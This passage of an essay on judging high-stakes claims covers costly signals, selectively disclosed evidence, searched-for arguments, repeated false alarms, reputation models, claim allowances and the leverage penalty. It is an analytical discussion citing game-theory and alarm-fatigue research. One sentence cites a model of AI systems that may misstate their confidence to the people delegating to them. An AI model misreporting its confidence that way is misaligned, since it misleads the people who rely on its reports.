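Another group could communicate only by burning money for the first 20 rounds. They burned about one point for each unit of the true number, half of what theory required, and still conveyed useful information. Once they could also send free messages, they soon almost stopped burning money.

### Claimants who cannot pay

A costly signal burdens the people the receiver wants to help. Everyone in need who completes the fund's five-unit application loses half the value of the help, and the fund gains only the knowledge that they made the effort.

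Some people in need are too ill or too busy to complete the application. Suppose this is true of half of them, and that one person in three is needy. The fund can still trust its applicants, but one in five of those who don't apply is also in need. A receiver who treats every missing signal as proof of a false claim will fail these people, who may well be the worst off.

Charging money can even select the wrong people. A $50 fee might be a burden of 12 units to a destitute person and 1 unit to a comfortable person. If help is worth 10 units to the first and 3 to the second, only the comfortable person will pay. The condition has to hold for the burden on each claimant, and a receiver who sees only the dollar amount may conclude that the person who paid is the needier one.

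Requiring effort before a claim is heard can also screen out truthful people in urgent need. Someone in a sinking boat has no time for a tedious application, so a rescue service that required one would mostly hear from people who were not in immediate danger. Fining false callers afterward avoids this problem and also spares truthful people who are poor, but it does not deter liars who couldn't pay the fine.

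## True evidence chosen by a persuader

A persuader who would be fined for false statements can still choose which true ones to make. A campaigner who wants a dam replaced can take a hundred photographs of it, show only the one with the worst crack, and truthfully swear that it is genuine. The models of lying don't cover this case, in which the receiver needs to know how the campaigner chose the photograph.

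### The fact and the choice to show it

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a biased coin that is equally likely to favor heads or tails, landing on the favored side two times in three. Someone flips it ten times and reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favors heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

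Suppose a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start, and a speaker who has seen ten flips truthfully names three that landed heads. Each head is twice as probable if the coin favors heads. If the speaker picked those three flips before seeing how they landed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favors heads, a credence of 89 percent. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the credence is 6 percent. If the speaker wants people to believe the coin favors heads, and names three heads whenever there are at least three, the report shows only that there were at least three. That happens 99.7 percent of the time if the coin favors heads and 70 percent of the time if it doesn't, so the credence is 59 percent.

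The receiver therefore has to update on the fact that this speaker, who chooses in this way, reported these flips. The essay, reprinted on Read the Sequences, applies the same rule to the Monty Hall problem, in which money is behind one of three doors, a contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, switching to door 3 wins two times in three. If the host would have opened door 2 whatever was behind it, the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the money. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the one with the money, switching always loses.

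In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky worked out how credence should change as a persuader talks. It should rise with each new point, because the persuader might have had nothing more to offer, and fall when the persuader stops because there are no more points. If the persuader calls out the coin's heads one at a time, credence that the coin is biased toward heads should be 81 percent after the fifth. It should then fall to 50 percent if the persuader stops because there are no more heads. Another commenter added that if lightning killed the persuader just after the opening sentence, credence should hardly move from one half, since the persuader did not run out of points.

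### The best of 100 readings

The same correction can turn strong evidence for a danger into strong evidence against it. Suppose an instrument has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is either 0 (no danger) or 1 (danger). Someone shows a reading of 2.5. If that is the only reading taken, it is about 7.4 (e²) times as probable when the true value is 1 as when it is 0.

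If it is the best of 100 readings, the density of the shown reading x for a true value m is

100 × φ(x − m) × Φ(x − m)⁹⁹,

where φ is the normal density and Φ(x − m) is the chance that any one reading falls below x. The last factor is the chance that the other 99 readings all fall below x. The factor of 100 is there because any of the readings could have been the best, and it cancels in the comparison. When the true value is 0, the other 99 all fall below 2.5 with probability 0.54. When it is 1, they do so with probability 0.001, because some of them would almost certainly have been higher. That difference outweighs the factor of 7.4, and the reading is 69 times as probable if the true value is 0.

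| Readings taken | What a best reading of 2.5 supports | Best reading at which the evidence is neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | danger, by 7.4 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | danger, by 4.2 to 1 | 2.0 |
| 33 | neither | 2.5 |
| 100 | no danger, by 69 to 1 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | no danger, by about 10²⁶ to 1 | 3.7 |

A receiver who doesn't know how many readings the sender took has to average over the possibilities. If the sender is equally likely to have taken one reading or 100, the reading of 2.5 favors no danger by 6.7 to 1. This is much closer to the result for 100 readings than to the result for one because, when there is no danger, a sender with 100 readings is 54 times as likely to have a 2.5 to show as a sender with one.

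### When selection helps the receiver

Evidence can remain informative after a persuader has selected it. *Strategic sample selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that, when errors are normal, the highest few results from a large sample are more informative than the same number taken at random, provided the receiver allows for the selection. The best of 100 normal readings exceeds the true value by about 2.5 on average, but its standard deviation is only 0.43, compared with 1 for a single reading. A receiver who knows this and begins with even odds would misjudge the danger 11 percent of the time from the best of 100, and 31 percent from one random reading.

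Whether selection hurts the receiver depends on the upper tail of the errors. In a 2018 draft of the paper, Di Tillio and colleagues show that it does when errors follow an exponential distribution. The best of 100 such readings has a standard deviation of 1.28, compared with 1 for a single reading. The Gumbel distribution is the boundary case, where picking the best of 100 just adds a constant to the reading, which an informed receiver subtracts. Errors in estimates of enormous stakes probably have heavy tails, since people can be wrong by many orders of magnitude. If so, selection harms even a receiver who knows exactly how many estimates there were.

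Selection can even help a receiver who is unaware of it, if that receiver acts only on very strong evidence. Suppose acting has such serious downsides that the receiver does so only on a reading above 4. Given one random reading, this receiver acts on one real danger in 740. If a persuader instead shows the highest of 100 readings and the receiver takes it for a single random one, the receiver acts on one real danger in eight, but false alarms rise from one in 31,600 safe cases to one in 316. This is a small net gain if 4 was the right threshold for a single reading. But a receiver who acts on any reading above 2.5 is much worse off, because the highest of 100 exceeds 2.5 in 46 percent of safe cases.

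### Silence as evidence

Sometimes a receiver can work out what a persuader is hiding. Suppose an agency wants as much money as possible from a ministry and has an engineer's rating of the damage to a dam, from 0 for sound to 1 for failing. The agency can show or withhold the rating but can't forge it. If the ministry knows the rating exists and thinks all values equally likely, it might at first take silence to mean an average of 0.5. Every agency with a higher rating would then show it, so silence would suggest an average of 0.25. Agencies with ratings above 0.25 would then show theirs, and so on until only a rating of 0 stayed hidden.

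Grossman and Milgrom separately published the unravelling argument in 1981. Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, summarises a version in which a seller who wants to convince a buyer of a product's quality has to reveal everything, because a rational buyer would otherwise assume the worst.

The argument assumes the ministry knows that the agency has a rating. Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) studied cases where the sender may have nothing to show, and *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) describes their model as the basis for later work. If there is an even chance that no engineer ever inspected the dam, an agency with a low rating can pass for one with no rating. In equilibrium, agencies hide every rating below 0.41, and the ministry treats silence as a rating of 0.41. If the chance that a rating exists is 90 percent, agencies hide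 ratings below 0.24, and if it is 99 percent, they hide those below 0.09.

People who receive alarming evidence usually know much less than this ministry. A stranger with a document about a secret weapons program might have only that document, or might also have a thousand others that point the other way. The receiver may not know what kinds of document exist, and then has no reason to find any particular document's absence suspicious.

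### Whether people discount for selection

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling in a laboratory game in which senders could show or withhold private information. Senders showed favorable information and withheld the unfavorable. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they had repeated feedback on how their guesses turned out. Senders' predictions of what receivers would do were accurate on average and closely related to how much the senders withheld.

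In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) distinguished hiding evidence from choosing which evidence to show. They assigned 414 students at Columbia and New York University to be senders or receivers for 30 rounds. A computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. The balls were lettered A to D, and the chance of drawing an A was 45 percent from the red urn and 10 percent from the yellow one. The sender saw the urn's color and a number of balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver one ball or up to three, depending on the session. The receiver then stated a probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when that probability was higher, and receivers earned more when it was more accurate.

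When the sender had drawn only one ball, receivers who saw an A put the probability of red at 0.82 on average, which is what the urns' contents imply. When the sender had drawn 50 balls and could show one, they put it at 0.64. If every sender showed an A whenever possible, the correct probability would be 0.50, because 50 draws from a yellow urn include at least one A 99.5 percent of the time.

In the sessions where senders could show three of 50 balls, 17 percent of senders mostly withheld their best balls when the urn was yellow. They earned 51 points a round, compared with 65 for those who always showed their best. An A was therefore slightly stronger evidence than in theory. Even so, when senders showed one ball of 50, receivers' guesses were about 10 points out of 100 higher than the senders' actual behavior justified. Farina and colleagues found that, among equally favorable messages,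 a pool of 50 balls lowered receivers' guesses by about two thirds as much as it should have.

Receivers in this experiment knew how many balls the sender had drawn. Farina and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory receivers often don't know how much evidence the sender had to choose from, so people may well discount a stranger's evidence less than these receivers did. A related experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, gave senders two attributes to disclose instead of one. Senders revealed more unfavorable information because they expected receivers to distrust a partial answer, but receivers did not become more sceptical.

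Requiring senders to fill every slot would have changed little. Senders who had drawn no more balls than they could show left about a third of the slots empty, but those with 50 balls nearly always filled them all. Asking for more evidence helps when the sender has few items to choose from. When senders drew ten balls, raising the number shown from one to three increased the correlation between the urn's color and the receiver's guess from 0.26 to 0.62. When they drew 50, the correlation was 0.23 with one ball shown and 0.15 with three. A receiver does better by choosing which item to see. If a campaigner has 100 photographs and the receiver asks for number 37 without knowing what it shows, that photograph counts as one random photograph.

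An opponent with access to evidence can also correct for selection. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) studies two advocates who want opposite responses from a receiver who averages whatever they show, without correcting for selection. Each advocate shows the items that would move the average in their favor. If both hold equally large random samples, their omissions balance and the average equals the true value. If one advocate holds three times as many readings as the other, the average is off by about 0.44 standard deviations. Read the Sequences makes a similar point about courts, where somebody has a motive to present each piece of evidence, but warns that many real questions have more than two sides. Pascal's mugging lacks this correction because the mugger faces no opponent with a stake in showing that the threat is empty.

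### Arguments found by search

A persuader can search for arguments as well as for facts. Suppose that one argument in 100 for a false conclusion would convince a particular receiver, and one in five for a true conclusion. If the speaker thought of only one argument and it is convincing, the likelihood ratio is 20. If the speaker tried 100 arguments and presented the most successful, the ratio falls to 1.6, because the speaker would find a convincing argument for a false conclusion 63 percent of the time. With 500 attempts the ratio is 1.007, so the receiver's being convinced is almost no evidence that the conclusion is true. This kind of search is useful to a persuader making claims of enormous stakes, because a receiver who multiplies probability by size may act on an argument that only slightly raises their credence.

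Yudkowsky's companion essay, *The Bottom Line*, imagines that the owner of one of two boxes hires a clever arguer to say that the owner's box contains a diamond. The arguer writes the conclusion first and then looks for reasons, so the conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more. *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) replies that making a convincing case for something false is often hard, so success still counts for a little. The two essays differ mainly over how easily the persuader can find such a case. If the persuader made 100 attempts, success is still weak evidence, as dkl9 argues, but at 500 attempts the remaining evidence is too small to matter.

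Alexander (2019), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes discovering that false arguments often seemed convincing. As a young reader, Alexander found Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world obviously correct, then the rebuttals, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. The cycle ended only when Alexander read other cranks, whose theories were all convincing but excluded one another. At least some of their arguments had to be wrong, so in ancient history Alexander's sense of being convinced could not distinguish true arguments from false ones. Alexander now accepts what professors of archaeology believe and refuses to update on a brilliant case against them, because in Bayesian terms an argument's persuasiveness is no evidence if false arguments sound as good as true ones.

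Alexander thinks most people should treat most strange arguments this way. One example is Pascal's mugging, which, to Alexander's knowledge, nobody has coherently refuted and which nobody lives by. The drawback is that, although people who act on arguments are more likely to become terrorists or believe in quack medicine, Alexander argues that only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. What sounds strange also varies between groups, and in some circles it is strange to say that astrology doesn't work. A law student commenting under the essay offered the history of eugenics as an example. Nearly everyone involved in legalizing compulsory sterilization in the United States had convincing arguments, and when the Supreme Court upheld it in 1927, the only dissenter, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons. The student could not tell whether Butler dissented because of religion,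 contrariness or luck.

Yudkowsky cautions that someone who knows a subject well and has taken a side probably already knows the best arguments for that side, and so can't assume that an opponent's uncomfortable fact has an equally good answer. Suspicion is more appropriate when a person hears only one side of a question for the first time, but that is also how most people would first hear of a real and unfamiliar danger. In the example above, a receiver who ignores every such argument ignores evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.007 when the speaker has tried 500 arguments, and of 20 when an engineer with no practice in persuasion offers the only argument she has.

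## Repeated alarms and the loss of trust

A receiver who hears from a source repeatedly can compare its earlier claims with what happened. Suppose a village employs a watchman to call out when wolves approach, and thinks the odds are 9 to 1 that he is honest. One in five of an honest watchman's alarms is false, because a dog can look like a wolf at dusk. A manipulator calls because he likes the company, and nine in ten of his alarms are false. An honest watchman's alarm is two ninths (0.2/0.9) as likely to be false as a manipulator's, so each false alarm multiplies the odds of honesty by two ninths.

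| False alarms so far | Credence that the watchman is honest | Chance that the next alarm is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 73% |
| 1 | 67% | 57% |
| 2 | 31% | 32% |
| 3 | 9% | 16% |

The last column falls more slowly than trust and never drops below 10 percent, because even a manipulator's alarm is true one time in ten. Trust can also recover. An honest watchman's alarm is eight times as likely to be true as a manipulator's, so one true alarm after three false ones would raise the probability that the watchman is honest from 9 to 44 percent.

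The villagers have to be able to tell which alarms were false. Suppose they run out shouting at each alarm and scare off half of the real wolves before anyone sees them. Then 60 percent of an honest watchman's alarms will look false, and 95 percent of a manipulator's. Three alarms without a visible wolf should lower the villagers' credence in the watchman's honesty only to 69 percent, but villagers who forget that they scare off wolves will lower it to 9 percent. More generally, when a warning leads people to prevent a disaster, the record often looks the same as if the warning had been false.

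### When a doubtful alarm still deserves an answer

The villagers, like the woman whose caller warned of a thief, can be right to act on a warning that is probably false. If responding costs C and would prevent a loss of L, they should respond when the probability of a wolf exceeds C/L. With a cost of 2 units and sheep worth 40, the threshold is 5 percent, and they should respond even after a hundred false alarms. With a cost of 10 units, the threshold is 25 percent, and they should stop after the third false alarm. If responding saves the sheep only half the time, both thresholds double.

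Answering also affects how often the watchman calls. A manipulator who finds that people always come may call more often, and once fewer than one alarm in 20 is true, the villagers lose by answering even at the lower burden. They therefore have to count the extra calls that answering will encourage against it.

The rule is easiest to exploit when the caller supplies L, the size of the loss. A watchman whom nobody answers any more can say that wolves are about to eat the whole village, which he values at 40,000 units. The villagers' threshold for responding then falls to a one in 20,000 chance that he is right. If they assume that one in ten of his alarms is true, whatever the subject, this alarm easily passes the threshold. But that rate comes from his alarms about sheep. For a claim of a different size, they need to know how often claims of that size are true, and he may never have made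 one before.

### Trust built on small matters

A manipulator can also build a good record on purpose. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied a receiver who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. Because the receiver can judge reliability only from conduct, a manipulator benefits from behaving reliably for a time, and in some situations he then benefits from using that reputation to deceive.

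A small example loosely based on Sobel's model shows when that happens. A receiver judges two yes-or-no questions and learns the answer to the first before facing the second. For each question, the receiver states a credence and loses the square of its distance from the truth, multiplied by the stakes. There is a 90 percent probability that the informant is a friend who always tells the truth. Otherwise the informant is an enemy who gains whatever the receiver loses.

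A receiver who has caught the enemy lying will ignore the second message, state a credence of one half, and lose a quarter of the second stakes. A receiver who still has 90 percent trust will lose 81 percent of those stakes if the enemy lies. Lying on the first matter therefore reduces the loss the enemy can cause on the second by 56 percent of the stakes. If the second matter is more than about 1.8 times as large as the first, the enemy always tells the truth on the first and lies on the second. If it is less than about 1.07 times as large, the enemy lies on the first. Between those ratios, the enemy lies on the first some of the time.

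When the second matter is much larger than the first, a true report on the first is no evidence that the sender is a friend, because an enemy would have made it too. Suppose a hundred matters worth one unit each come before one worth 1,000. If the receiver's trust starts at 90 percent, it is still exactly 90 percent after a hundred accurate reports. The receiver benefits from those reports, since even an enemy gives accurate information while waiting for the large matter, but they are no evidence that the sender will tell the truth about it.

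A receiver who can divide a large matter into equal parts does better. If the total stakes are 2 units, an enemy takes 1.62 when the receiver decides everything at once, 1.46 when the receiver decides a matter worth 0.2 before one worth 1.8, and 1.06 when the two matters are worth 1 each. One way to divide the stakes is to pay for a supposed rescue in instalments and check the results of each. Some decisions, such as whether to evacuate a city, can't be divided.

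Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, reach a conclusion that seems to conflict with this one. In their model, the receiver may have a hidden bias, and one of the two parties sets the stakes in each period. If the possible bias is large, the stakes should start small and grow. A biased receiver then behaves well early on to keep getting good information. But both of their parties gain from truthful communication even when the receiver is biased, so each has a reason to keep the relationship going. An enemy in the first example has no such shared interest, and growing stakes only give that enemy a reason to wait until the stakes are high.

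Lies are harder to catch when honest people also make mistakes. Bénabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to informants whose own information is unreliable, such as insiders and market gurus, and found that they can manipulate prices repeatedly without being fully found out. Suppose an honest guru is right 80 percent of the time and a dishonest one always says the opposite of what the evidence suggests. A wrong forecast then lowers trust from 90 percent to only 69 percent, whereas it would lower trust to zero if honest gurus were never wrong. The dishonest guru in their model instead sometimes tells the truth, to restore the reputation that makes later lies believable.

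Receivers can threaten never to listen again to anyone who deceives them, but they may not want to carry out the threat. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies repeated conversations with the only available expert. After a lie, both parties would gain by agreeing to start afresh, so an expert who expects this has less to fear from lying. The paper proves that when the parties can renegotiate, the receiver's payoff always stays some distance below the best possible under a threat that was certain to be carried out.

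All of these restraints work only if the future matters to the speaker. A liar has no reason to protect his reputation in the last conversation between two parties, and little reason when the present matter is far larger than everything that will follow it. Reputation therefore gives the least protection against a huge claim that the speaker will make only once, like that of Pascal's mugger, who doesn't expect to meet Pascal again. If a speaker claims that everything depends on a single act, and the claim is true, nobody's later reputation would matter much.

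### Honest advisers who keep quiet

Concern for reputation can also silence honest people. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) models an adviser who is either good and shares the decision maker's aims, or bad and always wants more action. The adviser receives a signal about whether action is needed and reports it. The decision maker acts, learns the truth, revises the adviser's reputation, and asks for advice again.

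A warning here means a report that favours action. A bad adviser always wants to warn, so giving a warning lowers trust in the adviser even when it turns out to be right. Suppose that signals are right 80 percent of the time, the decision maker starts with 90 percent trust in the adviser, good advisers report truthfully, and bad ones always warn. Trust then falls to 88 percent after a correct warning and to 64 percent after a false one. An adviser who says that all is well gains complete trust, even if disaster follows, because a bad adviser would never have said so.

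A good adviser who wants to be heard later may therefore suppress a warning now. With these numbers, suppressing it is worthwhile if the second decision matters more than about 85 times as much as the first, or about 12 times as much if trust starts at 50 percent. Decision makers who understand this will learn less from reassurance, and they can't simply treat warnings as more credible, because bad advisers still want to give them. Morris proves that if good advisers care enough about their reputations, advice conveys no information.

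Morris argues that judging advisers by what they have said makes bad advisers behave better and helps the decision maker identify them, but also discourages good advisers from speaking sincerely. Any of these three effects can be the largest. In some cases, a decision maker would do better to promise to forget what an adviser said the first time, if the promise were believable.

Morris's model suggests that a good adviser is most free to speak when the present matter has the highest stakes. A bad adviser is also most willing to lie then, so a receiver hears warnings from both and has only their earlier reputations to tell them apart.

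*A Reputation for Honesty* (2020) finds a related problem with promises. In its model, a speaker announces an action in advance and is either an honest type who always keeps the promise or an opportunist who may not. Opportunists may make attractive promises more often than honest speakers do, so an attractive promise can itself lower trust. Both types therefore have to choose between promises that people will believe and promises that would be worth more if believed.

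### Limits on the number of alarms

A receiver can also limit how often a source may claim that something is urgent. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) begins with an example in which two people vote on a proposal and each cares about the result either a little or a lot. If ties went to whoever claimed to care a lot, both would always claim it. But if there are two proposals and each person may claim to care a lot about only one, each does best to name the one they care about more.

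The general method links many decisions of the same kind and requires each person to make every type of claim exactly as often as it should be true on average. Someone who has a pressing need one time in ten may claim it on only 10 occasions in 100. A false claim today uses up a claim that may be needed later, so people do best to be as truthful as their allowance permits. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as the number of linked decisions grows, the results approach those that full honesty would give. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) later corrected one bound in the paper and confirmed the theorem. The method needs no fines or payments. Guo and Horner, in a study of how to allocate goods over time, point out that where payments are impossible, linking future decisions to present claims is the only way to get truthful information.

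The limit will sometimes block true claims. Suppose a town has a one in ten chance of an emergency each day, independently of other days, and may call for help ten times in 100 days. More than ten emergencies occur in 42 percent of such periods, and on average about 12 percent of all emergencies go unanswered. Over 10,000 days with a limit of 1,000 calls, the unanswered share falls to about 1.2 percent. Jackson and Sonnenschein's bound on the share of forced lies shrinks at the same rate, in proportion to 1/√K for K decisions.

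Real emergencies tend to come in runs, during epidemics, wars and storm seasons, but the theorem assumes that they don't. Suppose the daily chance of an emergency is 30 percent in one period out of five and 5 percent in the others. The average is still one in ten, so the limit is still ten calls. But in a bad period the town has about 30 emergencies and can report only ten, so about 40 percent of all emergencies now go unanswered. Most of the unanswered ones fall in the worst periods, and longer records of the same kind would not help unless the limit covered several periods together. In Jackson and Sonnenschein's trading example, a seller who happens to value all 500 of her goods highly would lose by taking part, because the rules require her to claim low values for many of them. They let participants withdraw from the whole scheme in such a case. A town has no such option, but a receiver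 could raise the limit when evidence that the caller doesn't control, such as river gauges, points to a bad period.

Limits can work even if the receiver never learns whether any claim was true. Jain's *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback* (2026) returns to the think tank that gains 2 units from reform 2 and 1 from reform 1, whichever is good, and could expect only 1 unit from a single recommendation to the lawmaker. Here a new pair of reforms comes up every month, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker counts recommendations and accepts reform 2 in exactly half of the months. Once the think tank has recommended one reform that many times, the lawmaker treats any further recommendation of it as a recommendation of the other. The think tank can't change the total, so it gains nothing by lying about which reform is good in a given month. If it tells the truth, the lawmaker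 always passes the good reform and the think tank averages 1.5 units.

Who benefits depends on the size of the allowance. The think tank would like to recommend reform 2 in two thirds of the months. It would then average 5/3 units, the most it could get even if it could commit in advance to a policy for giving advice. But the lawmaker would be only 75 percent sure of each recommendation of reform 2, and would be no better off than in the single conversation.

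A lawmaker who enforces an allowance must sometimes ignore a recommendation that is probably right. Jain shows that this happens in only a small share of months if the counting periods are long, but it is essential. According to an earlier result by Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos, if the receiver always does what seems best at the time, repetition gains this kind of sender nothing. (A later section takes up rules of this kind for a single claim.)

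A think tank with a fixed allowance also has no reason to tell the truth, since any choice of months serves it equally well. The watchman who calls for company is in the same position. With a limit of ten calls, he wastes at most ten evenings, but his calls are no more accurate. Jackson and Sonnenschein's method gives a reason for honesty only to people who want help more when they need it.

Neither method helps much with a claim that is made only once. The receiver has to know how often such claims should be true and hear enough of them for the average to be informative. If the true rate is one in a billion, the right allowance for a single speaker is practically zero, and a speaker with a true claim would be silenced along with all those making false ones.

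### What false alarms do to listeners

Animals also learn to distrust particular callers. In *Assessment of Meaning and the Detection of Unreliable Signals by Vervet Monkeys* (1988), Cheney and Seyfarth repeatedly played wild monkeys in Kenya a recording of one monkey's call announcing a rival group when no such group was near. Listeners gradually stopped responding. They then also largely ignored a different-sounding call with a similar meaning from the same monkey, but still responded to that call from other monkeys. In tests with leopard and eagle alarms, listeners who had learned to ignore a monkey's false alarms about one predator still reacted to its alarms about the other. The monkeys thus judged each caller's reliability separately on each subject. That is reasonable for honest mistakes, but a liar may be unreliable on every subject.

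In laboratory experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz warned participants of an electric shock, cancelled it, and then warned them again. Physical signs of fear, such as changes in heart rate, were weaker the second time. But people may still act on a warning that frightens them less, as when someone who feels calmer at a second fire alarm still leaves the building.

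Hospital monitors raise many false alarms. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded more than 2.5 million alarms, many of them silent, from 77 intensive-care beds in 31 days. Of the 12,671 abnormal-heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 89 percent were false. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly when the previous two hours had brought more alarms that needed no action. The film can't show whether the nurses had lost trust in the alarms or were tired or busy.

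Tornado warnings can be used to test whether false alarms lead to more deaths. About three quarters of the warnings that the US National Weather Service issued in 2008 were false alarms. After a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, a hospital nurse there told the meteorologist Jon Davies that constant sirens had left people "tone deaf" (Davies 2011, *Do we warn too much*). In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the United States with different false alarm rates, allowing for other influences on casualties. Where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher. They also estimated that a fall in the national false alarm rate over those years had reduced deaths by 4 to 11 percent.

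Forecasters can't simply warn less often, because they would also miss more tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and warning time had about equal effects on casualties, and concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by trading one for the other.

Two surveys found little sign that false alarms make people ignore later warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. Respondents thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false-alarm rate did not correlate with the actual rate in their county. Neither the actual rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they took shelter. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, studied coastal residents whom officials had urged to leave before two hurricanes in the summer of 1996. The false alarm for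 the first hurricane had little influence on whether residents left before the second.

Some of the disagreement probably arises because the studies measure different things. The surveys record what people say they do, while Simmons and Sutter count deaths and injuries but don't observe anyone's decision, so regional differences that their model omits could explain part of the result. The rule for responding to doubtful alarms also predicts that false alarms will affect some people more than others. Sheltering for half an hour is a small burden compared with being killed, so even if false alarms lowered people's belief in warnings a good deal, sheltering could still be worthwhile for most of them. Only people for whom it was barely worthwhile to begin with, such as those with no shelter close by, would change what they do, and they may be the most likely to die.

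In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked participants to decide, night after night, whether to salt roads against ice. They followed advice less when it had produced many false alarms, but a small reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both compliance and decisions. A forecast of a 30 percent chance of ice is not a false alarm if the roads stay clear.

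### Honest error and deliberate deceit

A record of false alarms may reflect dishonesty or lack of skill, which are easy to confuse. *The Confidence Game* (2026), which models people deciding how much to delegate to AI systems that may misstate their confidence, includes both the sender's honesty and the sender's ability. Suppose the village thinks that 80 percent of watchmen are honest and able, 10 percent are honest but have poor eyesight, and 10 percent are manipulators, and that the last two groups are both wrong nine times in ten. After three false alarms, the chance that the watchman is honest and able is 4 percent, and the other two possibilities have 48 percent each. Because those two groups are wrong equally often, further false alarms won't help the village tell whether he has poor eyesight or is a manipulator.

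A watchman may raise false alarms because he sees poorly or because he is manipulating the villagers. The difference doesn't matter when they decide whether to turn out tonight, because both kinds of watchman are right equally rarely. It matters for what they do next, since spectacles would help only the one who sees poorly. To tell which kind he is, the villagers should look at his other errors. A watchman with poor eyesight also misses real wolves and calls out on nights when nobody is awake to come, while a manipulator makes only the mistakes he gains from.

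Punishing honest forecasters and manipulators alike for false alarms discourages true warnings. Suppose a warning saves a town 100 units if the danger is real and loses it 5 units of work either way. A forecaster who cares only about the public should then warn whenever the chance of danger exceeds 5 percent, and at that threshold 19 warnings in 20 will be false. If the town fines forecasters 20 units for each false alarm, a forecaster who weighs the fine along with the public's losses will warn only when the chance exceeds 21 percent. Over 100 days with a 10 percent chance of disaster, the town will then get no warnings. It will save 500 units of work but lose, on average, 1,000 units that warnings would have saved. A manipulator who gains 30 units from each response, and is wrong nine times in ten, will carry on despite the fine. Deterring him takes a fine of more than 33 units, which would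 stop honest forecasters from warning about any danger with a probability below 29 percent.

The town can do better by asking for a probability and fining the forecaster according to how far it was from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the danger comes and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the fine is 40 units times the square of that distance, and that it applies on quiet days too. A forecaster who believes there is a 10 percent chance of danger expects to pay the least by saying 10 percent, which costs him 3.6 units on average. Saying nothing counts as zero and would cost him 4. A manipulator who announces certain disaster and is wrong nine times in ten expects to pay 36 units for a gain of 30, so he stops making that claim.

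A manipulator may do better by claiming only a small chance of disaster. If the town acts on any chance above 5 percent, he can say 6 percent every time. When nothing happens, he loses about a seventh of a unit and still collects 30. The town would need about 50 such claims without a disaster before it had reason to be suspicious, because even if each disaster really had a 6 percent chance, none would happen in 50 tries about one time in 22. If the stakes are large enough for the town to act on a chance of one in a billion, nobody could live long enough to compile a record that would expose him.

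## The leverage penalty and its critics

When no record could expose a speaker, the receiver has to rely on the prior. Yudkowsky first posed Pascal's mugging as a puzzle about priors. If a receiver's values have no upper limit, a standard way of choosing priors gives no usable guidance on how to respond to the mugger or on any other decision.

### Stakes that outgrow their descriptions

A complexity-based prior makes a hypothesis less probable the more information it takes to specify. The usual version represents each hypothesis as a computer program and halves its prior probability for each extra bit in the shortest such program. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits starts at about one in a million, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million brings it to about even odds.

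*Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky 2013) starts with a case in which this prior protects the receiver. A mugger with powers from outside our universe offers to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives. The offer is short in English, but a program specifying the outer universe, its laws and the mugger's state of mind might well need more than 332 bits. The offer's prior probability would then be below 2⁻³³², or about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the expected number of lives saved would be less than one.

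Suppose the mugger instead offers a googolplex lives, which is 10 raised to the power of a googol. To offset that number, the program would need more than 10²⁰ bits for every atom in the observable universe. But a few symbols can describe a googolplex, so the larger offer adds perhaps a line to the program.

The problem affects every decision, because an expected value is a sum over all the hypotheses a receiver thinks possible. Take the hypotheses that some act will affect 3↑↑3 people, 3↑↑4 people, 3↑↑5 people and so on, where 3↑↑n is a tower of n threes. Say the first takes 100 bits to describe, which gives it a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and each later one takes one more bit than the last. Since 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, the first adds only 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ people to the sum. The second is half as probable, but 3↑↑4 has 3.6 trillion digits, and multiplying it by 2⁻¹⁰¹ removes only about 30 of them.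 Each later term is larger still, so the sum has no limit. The same happens for every act, because any act might conceivably have such effects.

Peter de Blanc discussed a variant of the puzzle with Yudkowsky in 2006. The next year he proved that, under mild conditions, a computable measure of value has a well-defined expected value only if it is bounded. The result applies to any agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations.

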